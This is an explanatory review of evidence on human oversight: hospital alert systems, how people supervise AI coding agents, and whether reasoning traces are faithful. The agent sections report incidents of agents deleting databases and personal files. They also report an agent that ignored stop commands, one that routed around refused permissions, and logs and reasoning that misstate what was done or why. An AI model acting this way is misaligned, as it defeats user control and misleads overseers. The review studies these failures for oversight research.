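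The researchers' definition of sepsis could also have affected the result, because it included only patients who had at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to give this treatment to more patients with mild infections, the average patient counted as having sepsis would have been less ill, and the mortality rate would have fallen even if no lives were saved. After the launch, the hospitals recorded more patients with sepsis (7.9 a day, up from 7.2) and about the same number of deaths (0.75 a day, compared with 0.74). But winter infections could explain the rise in patients, and their median organ-failure score was the same in both periods.

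When nurses said they would notify a doctor, patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when nurses left the alert unanswered, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts saved lives this way. But patients also got antibiotics about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered "no infection suspected", a difference that just missed statistical significance. That answer seems unlikely to speed up antibiotics, so the patients whose alerts went unanswered probably differed in some way, which is the same problem as in the TREWS study.

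In 2013, Bailey and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which nurses on general medical wards received real-time alerts about patients at risk of deterioration. These alerts did not change any patient outcome either. COMPOSER may have worked better because it focused on one condition with a standard treatment, and because the hospitals spent about six months preparing for it. The COMPOSER study may also have found a benefit only because it had no randomised control group.

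### Alerting the rapid response team

Alerts can also go straight to people whose job is to respond. The Epic Deterioration Index, part of a widely used electronic record system, sent such alerts at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the study followed 23,132 high-risk patients. Mortality fell from 23.1 percent before the hospitals introduced the alerts to 18.6 percent afterwards. Staff called the rapid response team in 37.5 percent of stays, up from 25.3 percent, while transfers to intensive care did not increase.

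The patients before and after differed, and adjusting for their risk reduces the fall in the odds of death from 24 percent to 18 percent. An 18 percent reduction in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1 percent to 19.8 percent, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. Adjusting for patients' risk cannot remove the effect of other improvements in care over the same period.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, the team was active in about 12 more, and there were 3 to 5 fewer deaths. If the additional calls accounted for all of that drop, roughly one in three or four of them saved a life. That would make rapid response teams extraordinarily effective, so something else probably contributed. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff education and greater awareness, and the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, attributed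 the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

A study of the Advance Alert Monitor had a better comparison group. Kaiser Permanente, a health provider, introduced the system at 19 Californian hospitals at different times, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting for it. This design accounts for general trends in care better than a before-and-after study. Death within 30 days of an alert was 16 percent less likely with the system, as Taj and colleagues report (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). But the hospitals did not get the system in random order, and those ready for it early may have been improving in other ways.

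Deaths were lower with CONCERN, the Epic index and the Advance Alert Monitor, but transfers to intensive care rose with CONCERN, did not rise with the Epic index and fell with the Advance Alert Monitor. A transfer can mean that staff recognised a problem early or that they failed to prevent it, so hospitals can't judge a warning system by the number of transfers alone.

### Pooling the randomised trials

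Yin and colleagues found 28 randomised trials of ways to monitor patients outside intensive care. They used a network meta-analysis, which compares several approaches at once through a shared comparison, here standard care. Their main analysis of deaths used only six trials, with 13,716 observations.

| Type of system | Odds ratio for death (95% credible interval) | Odds ratio for a move to intensive care (95% credible interval) |
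|---|---|---|
| Alerts from fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer events than with standard care. The estimate for predictive models is above 1, which suggests more deaths, but the interval ranges from a large reduction in the odds of death to a doubling. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low, and they warn against concluding that any type of system is ineffective.

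The estimate for predictive models comes from just two trials. In 2014, Kollef and colleagues tested alerts sent to a rapid response team. CoMET, published in 2026, tested displays at patients' beds. Clinicians in CoMET tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display switched on, which could make the display look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to die.

Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of their main analysis, although it had more than four times as many observations as the six trials combined. Their review covered care outside intensive care, and CONCERN included both settings without reporting separate results for ordinary wards. CONCERN also reported deaths as hazard ratios, which they did not treat as equivalent to odds ratios. These reasons are sound, since a warning may add less where staff already watch patients continuously. But the exclusion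 means the pooled result provides little evidence about whether CONCERN works. CONCERN's hazard ratio of 0.64 falls just inside the interval for predictive models.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, was much more favourable. It combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts and found 29 percent lower mortality, with a larger benefit for machine learning. Only six studies were randomised. The analysis used the other 30 to set a starting assumption, then updated it with the randomised trials. Small trials can change that assumption only slightly, so any bias in the non-randomised studies carries over into the result.

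The same pattern appears in research on the National Early Warning Score, a simpler system that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* reports an apparent reduction in deaths only in before-and-after studies with no control group. The cluster-randomised trial and the non-randomised studies with a comparison group showed no improvement. Hospitals that introduce a warning system usually train staff and pay more attention to deterioration at the same time, and a before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the score.

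Most randomised trials, by contrast, are too small to detect a realistic benefit. If a system reduced deaths by a fifth, from the 0.95 percent on CONCERN's usual-care units to 0.76 percent, a trial would need about 74,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more to account for the similarity of patients on the same ward.

Hospitals could reach such numbers by introducing alerts ward by ward in random order. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN, a trial that did this at five hospitals with a simple rule-based sepsis alert. The software ran on every ward from the start, but its alerts stayed hidden on each ward until that ward's turn came. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN to their analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and its interval narrowed from 0.35–2.30 to 0.53–1.41.

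## Do people watch AI agents at work and interrupt them?

People can usually stop an AI agent at any time, so early intervention depends mostly on whether they are watching and notice the problem in time. Usage records show that people do interrupt agents, and experienced users more often than beginners. But many developers say they rarely follow a run closely, and in one large collection of sessions, users corrected agents ten times as often after an agent's turn as during it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, so it may not apply to agents that do other work.

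### What a user can see and do

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop's payment page. The agent may first propose a plan, which she can approve, change or reject. While it works, she can read a summary of its reasoning and a list of its actions, such as opening files and running commands. She can also see which lines of code it adds and deletes. An agent that uses a web browser may show her the pages it opens and the buttons it clicks.

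Depending on the user's settings, the agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. She can also press a stop button at any time or redirect the agent with a new instruction. When the agent asks for permission, it waits for her answer even if she is looking elsewhere, but the stop button helps only if she has already noticed a problem.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

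The largest study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It used Claude to classify them because privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading them.

Anthropic measured interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

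At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions.

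Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also listed the most common reasons why users interrupt Claude and why Claude stops on its own.

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
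| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
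| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder tasks on its API, which other companies use to build their own agents. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

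### Interrupting without watching closely

Active monitoring by experienced users could explain the rise in interruptions, but so could other causes. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, whereas a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions could rise as people turn approvals off, even if nobody watches more closely. The figures are also averages across many users. Even among users with 750 sessions of experience, more than half of sessions did not use full auto-approval, and some of the extra interruptions may have come from those sessions.

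Many interruptions don't require the user to have read the trace. A user can notice that an agent is slow, or change the requirements, without looking at its work. Only the largest category of interruptions, missing context and corrections, clearly suggests that the user had noticed a problem. If its 32 percent share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for that reason in about 3 percent of turns (0.32 × 9 percent).

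The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised agents differently from the start. The comparison covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

How much independence people give AI agents seems to depend a great deal on the person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, while the kind of work explained only 2.1 percent.

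The 9 percent rate is also hard to judge as high or low, because Anthropic did not report how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose that beginners' agents go wrong in 10 percent of turns, and that experienced users' agents go wrong in 20 percent because their tasks are harder. If every interruption catches an error, beginners catch 50 percent of errors and experienced users catch 45 percent, even though experienced users interrupt almost twice as often.

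A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less because less went wrong, but paying less attention would also have lowered the number.

Anthropic did not randomly vary how much of Claude's work users could see, so its data cannot show whether a live display makes people intervene earlier. A suitable experiment would show some users the full trace and others only a stop button and the final result, then count the errors each group stopped before they did damage.

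### When the agent pauses

An agent can also return control by asking a question, which doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that questions and interruptions both became more common with task complexity, but questions increased faster. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

This suggests that Claude can sometimes tell when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Questions also don't help when an agent is confidently wrong, so a user who relies on them may miss the error.

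Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5 percent. The interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but Anthropic had found more questions than interruptions on complex tasks. The two groups of users may have set different kinds of tasks, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. *SWE-chat* did not break its figures down by task complexity, so it did not test whether questions increase on harder tasks.

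Once a turn had ended, users in the same study corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46 percent of their prompts. They did so about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code as when they had written it themselves. So they were clearly paying attention to the results, even though they seldom stopped the agent midway. They often had little reason to stop it, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and nine in ten took less than 90 seconds.

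In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66 percent wanted it to check in about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40 percent of the others.

How closely people look at a request seems to depend on what the agent is asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of proposed plans. Most individual commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified, although approval fatigue may also contribute. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they can change it before the agent has done any work.

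Requests for permission are also becoming rarer. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with them switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. That figure reflects fewer pauses by the agent, so it does not show whether users stop it less often. With fewer pauses, users have to be watching to prevent a mistake that the software misses.

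### What developers say they do

Interviews suggest that people rarely watch AI agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

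Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers watched so little because they had divided their work into small tasks. An agent finishes a small task quickly, and the developer can then test the result and discard it if necessary, so ignoring the trace is often sensible. That makes less sense on a long task, where an early mistake can spoil an hour of work.

A more recent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found a wider range of habits. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about oversight. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

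| How respondents oversee agents | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The percentages of people who chose interrupting and who chose little monitoring add up to more than 100, so at least 10 of the 107 respondents chose both. Both answers can be true of the same person, who may ignore an agent while it writes tests but watch it closely when it changes a customer database. About 70 percent of respondents said they paid more attention to important or risky work, and 32 percent paid less once an agent had proved reliable. One interviewee stepped in when an agent reported a change but did not show it.

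People don't always read a trace when one is available. In the same survey, 42.1 percent said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning, or read less of it, because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee said following the reasoning too closely turned him from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or had changed more than requested (51 percent). Developers can often correct these problems after the run. Only about a third had intervened to stop the agent from running a risky command or changing a file it should not touch, where waiting until the end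 could be too late. These situations may be rarer, or people may miss them.

All these figures come from volunteers describing their own behaviour. People interested enough in supervising agents to answer a survey about it may watch them more closely than most, and "when needed" can mean anything from constant attention to an occasional glance.

### Why attention leaves the screen

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agents' traces hard to understand and felt that watching wasted their time. A wait of a minute or two is awkward to fill, and participants could not predict how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds,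 or like an hour". Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media.

Pu and colleagues then tested a side panel called Sidecar with 16 people. The panel lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user, suggests ideas to explore, and lets users ask it questions without disturbing the agent. Each participant spent about 15 minutes on a task with the panel and 15 on a similar task without it, and the researchers balanced the order. Half the participants made short videos, and the others built small web applications.

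| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of involvement in the agent's work (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The time participants spent on other tabs understates how much their attention wandered, because they could also look at their phones while the agent's tab stayed open, as one did.

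Six participants said the panel helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else and intervened. Without the panel, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

This experiment compared the same people with more and less information, which isn't possible with the usage records. But Pu and colleagues did not report how many errors people stopped or how soon. The panel also gave people something to do while they waited, which may have kept them on the page as much as the information did. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the agent's code. Something similar may have happened to the nuclear plant operators who detected fewer deviations when they had extra screens about the automation.

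Running several agents at once divides attention further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that about 67 percent of organisational users and 64 percent of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never had two agents working at the same time during the period it covers. Among users at OpenAI, 11 percent kept to one agent at a time, and nearly 29 percent had five or more working at once at some point. Someone who splits her time equally among five agents, watching one at a time, misses about 80 percent of what each one does.

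### When a stop comes too late

Even a user who is watching may not be able to stop an agent in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. Such reports favour dramatic cases, so they show how attempts to stop an agent can fail, but not how often they do.

In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. To prevent this, somebody would have had to stop the agent before the deletion began, since even a quick reaction after that could only have saved whatever remained. A permission request could have prevented the deletion, but only if the user had read it properly.

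In another incident, a user asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A different agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted an entire section of a disk. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but agents can take many actions in one run. If each of 100 actions had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be 55 percent (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). In practice, the risk varies greatly between agents. An agent that only edits files with saved earlier versions may never do anything irreversible, while one that answers customers'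 emails does so routinely.

The stop control can also fail. In one of the reported incidents, an agent began deleting large numbers of messages from a Gmail inbox and continued after repeated commands to stop. Refusing permission may not stop an agent either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had tried to set.

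Redirecting an agent is often less effective than stopping it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent mid-run was inefficient and unreliable. One said that even after he gave an agent the right information, it "doesn't get back on track", so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Someone who expects to have to start over may prefer to let the agent finish, even if the run looks doubtful, and fix the result afterward. That is reasonable if the result is code she can discard, but not if the agent is about to send a payment.

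## How a visible trace can raise confidence without exposing errors

A user who reads an agent's trace and has time to stop the agent may still approve a wrong result. Suppose an agent books a hotel for a conference. The user may miss an error that is visible in the trace, such as a line showing that the agent compared prices for the wrong weekend. The trace may also omit an error, for example by never mentioning refunds when the agent failed to check whether the booking is refundable. Or the trace may misstate why the agent chose the hotel, giving its location as the reason when the agent really chose it because the user had mentioned liking that chain.

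A better layout can help users catch errors they would otherwise overlook, because the evidence is already on the screen. To notice an omission, the user has to think of something the trace doesn't mention. Even a careful reader can miss a false reason in the trace, because it may be a sensible one. A user who misses any of these problems may finish reading more confident than when she started.

### Checking a web agent's work

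*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visits.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could watch the agent work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other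 happened to be watching at the right moment.

The trace could also be wrong about what the agent had done. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have found the mistake by checking the cart, but not by rereading the log.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. Reviewing the specification took almost nine minutes per task,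 compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

People who approved wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

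For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
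| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

There were only 48 judgements per interface, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements (37 against 35). The reported averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain seems to have come from accepting two more right answers, not from catching more errors.

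The change in confidence may matter more. With the original interface, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they approved a right answer than when they approved a wrong one. This lower confidence was some warning of an error, and a doubtful user might check again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, participants were about equally confident in both cases. But each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 approvals, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in confidence ranges from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) to a very large effect (1.88). The time saved on catching errors is also uncertain.

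Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the extra confidence, but they did not test an interface without them. The researchers added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly listed it as met. The new interface therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form.

In the second and third studies, participants reviewed runs that had already finished, so the results show how well people check an agent's work from its trace, but not whether a clearer trace would lead them to stop the agent sooner.

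### What readers fail to notice

An experiment with 800 people gives firmer evidence about which errors readers miss. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each participant one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

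| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5 percent of people reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4 percent who reported one when steps were missing probably hadn't noticed the gap. Contradictions and invented details are easier to spot because a reader can point to the words at fault.

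Participants who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 among those who saw a sound explanation. Those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99. Missing the error could have kept trust high, but people who already agreed with the verdict may also have read less critically and so missed the error. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers could not assign people to notice or miss an error.

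Park and colleagues assigned each explanation a hedged tone ("might", "possibly"), a neutral one or a confident one ("definitely", "obvious"). Participants reported errors in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. Trust barely changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70, in the same order). The percentages appear to include explanations with no error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. The effect of tone was largest for missing steps, which give readers the fewest clues that something is wrong.

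Missing steps were also the most common fault in explanations that the researchers collected from six AI models. Having another AI model review explanations helps only partly. The reviewer found 31 percent of the missing steps when told to look for errors in general. It found 90 percent when told to look for missing steps, but it then also objected to half of the sound explanations.

These results may not carry over fully to agents. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. But the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone glancing at an agent's trace gets no such reminder and might notice even less.

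### When the checks pass

Traces of coding agents often include automated test results. Although a failed test is a useful warning, passing results can lead users to stop looking for errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and contained a silent error in the remaining two. A silent error is one that no failed check, warning or visible fault reveals.

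One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds but still passed the checks. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence barely predicted success. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent error and 4.12 when they had not.

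Most of the people who missed errors had tried to check the code, as the researchers found by following each attempt through several stages.

| What participants did | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
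| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. The most common failure was to check the work without checking anything relevant to the error. Many people reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five attempts, the participant produced output that exposed the error but misread it.

The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but some still treated a pass as proof. One said of his own tests and the supplied checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In this experiment, code that passed was as likely to be wrong as right, because all the correct code and all the code with silent errors passed, and there were equal amounts of each.

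Code that passes its checks is more likely to be correct if the agent that wrote it is usually right. If an agent writes correct code 90 percent of the time and the checks catch half of its errors, code that passes is correct about 95 percent of the time (0.90 / 0.95). A user who has seen many passes from such an agent has good reason to rely on them. But the remaining errors are ones the checks can't find, so running the same checks again won't expose them.

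A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with failed checks, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that pattern is real, it is a problem for reliable agents, because their users will usually see a long run of good work between failures.

However, only six people contributed to the figure of 1 in 11, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of the silent errors in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. The pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for these differences in difficulty, but they call it suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent errors before and after a visible failure (39 and 40 percent).

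Seeing their results seems to have helped participants more. After the first round, they learned how their three solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their checks were better targeted, though not more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

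Participants also spent longer on the tasks in which they fixed a silent error, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. That doesn't show that slower checking finds more errors, since finding an error creates extra work.

### Does the reasoning show what drove the answer?

The trace itself can also give a false account of why a model reached its answer. Researchers often test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning that does is called faithful. If the reasoning justifies B on other grounds, the reader gets a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause.

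In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily faithful. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints that had swayed it least often, in 39.7 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9 percent. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did.

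How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints about the user's opinion 53.9 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment with 445 logic puzzles, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A trace could therefore reveal some influences often and others almost never.

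The percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same answers, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often a trace misleads people in ordinary use.

Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The reasoning behind at least one of those answers must be wrong, but it can look sensible by itself, so a user who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect a problem. The paper's own tests found further cases, including some in which the reasoning made no false claim but left out an important part of the decision.

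Even an informative working text is of little use to someone who reads only the answer. Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a much shorter answer. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but short answers leave out most things, so brevity could explain some of the gap. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from the same 12 models and found that the working text and the answer diverged in 55.4 percent of them. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in Young's test, the figure was 92.5 percent.

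Some companies don't show users the model's full reasoning. According to Conklin and North's *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), OpenAI's developer interface provides summaries and hides the reasoning itself, while the interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text. A summary is easier to read, but summarizing is another step where something important can be lost.

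Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was right. A model can accurately report bad reasoning, which at least gives the reader a chance to spot the flaw, or reach a right answer for reasons it doesn't report. The paper also found that models were less certain of their answers when those answers were less faithful to the reasoning before them, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Showing the model's uncertainty might therefore give users information that the text does not.

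Traces can still help catch misconduct. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a trace can help a monitor even if it doesn't fully reflect the model's internal workings, as long as it tends to change when the model does something dangerous. An agent that plans to delete a database, for example, will often have to write down the steps. But a trace with no sign of trouble is weaker evidence of safety than a suspicious trace is of misconduct.

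### Explanations of wrong diagnoses

Doctors have the expertise to check an AI system's reasons, so explanations should help them more than they help most people. A 2023 trial in *JAMA* tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. They saw some predictions from a standard AI model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw images that explained each prediction.

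Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations may have recovered about 2 points of that loss, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points, which would be more than half the loss.

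The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this and still did not recover from being misled. An image that highlights part of an X-ray shows where a model found its evidence, but the clinician has to work out whether that evidence makes sense.

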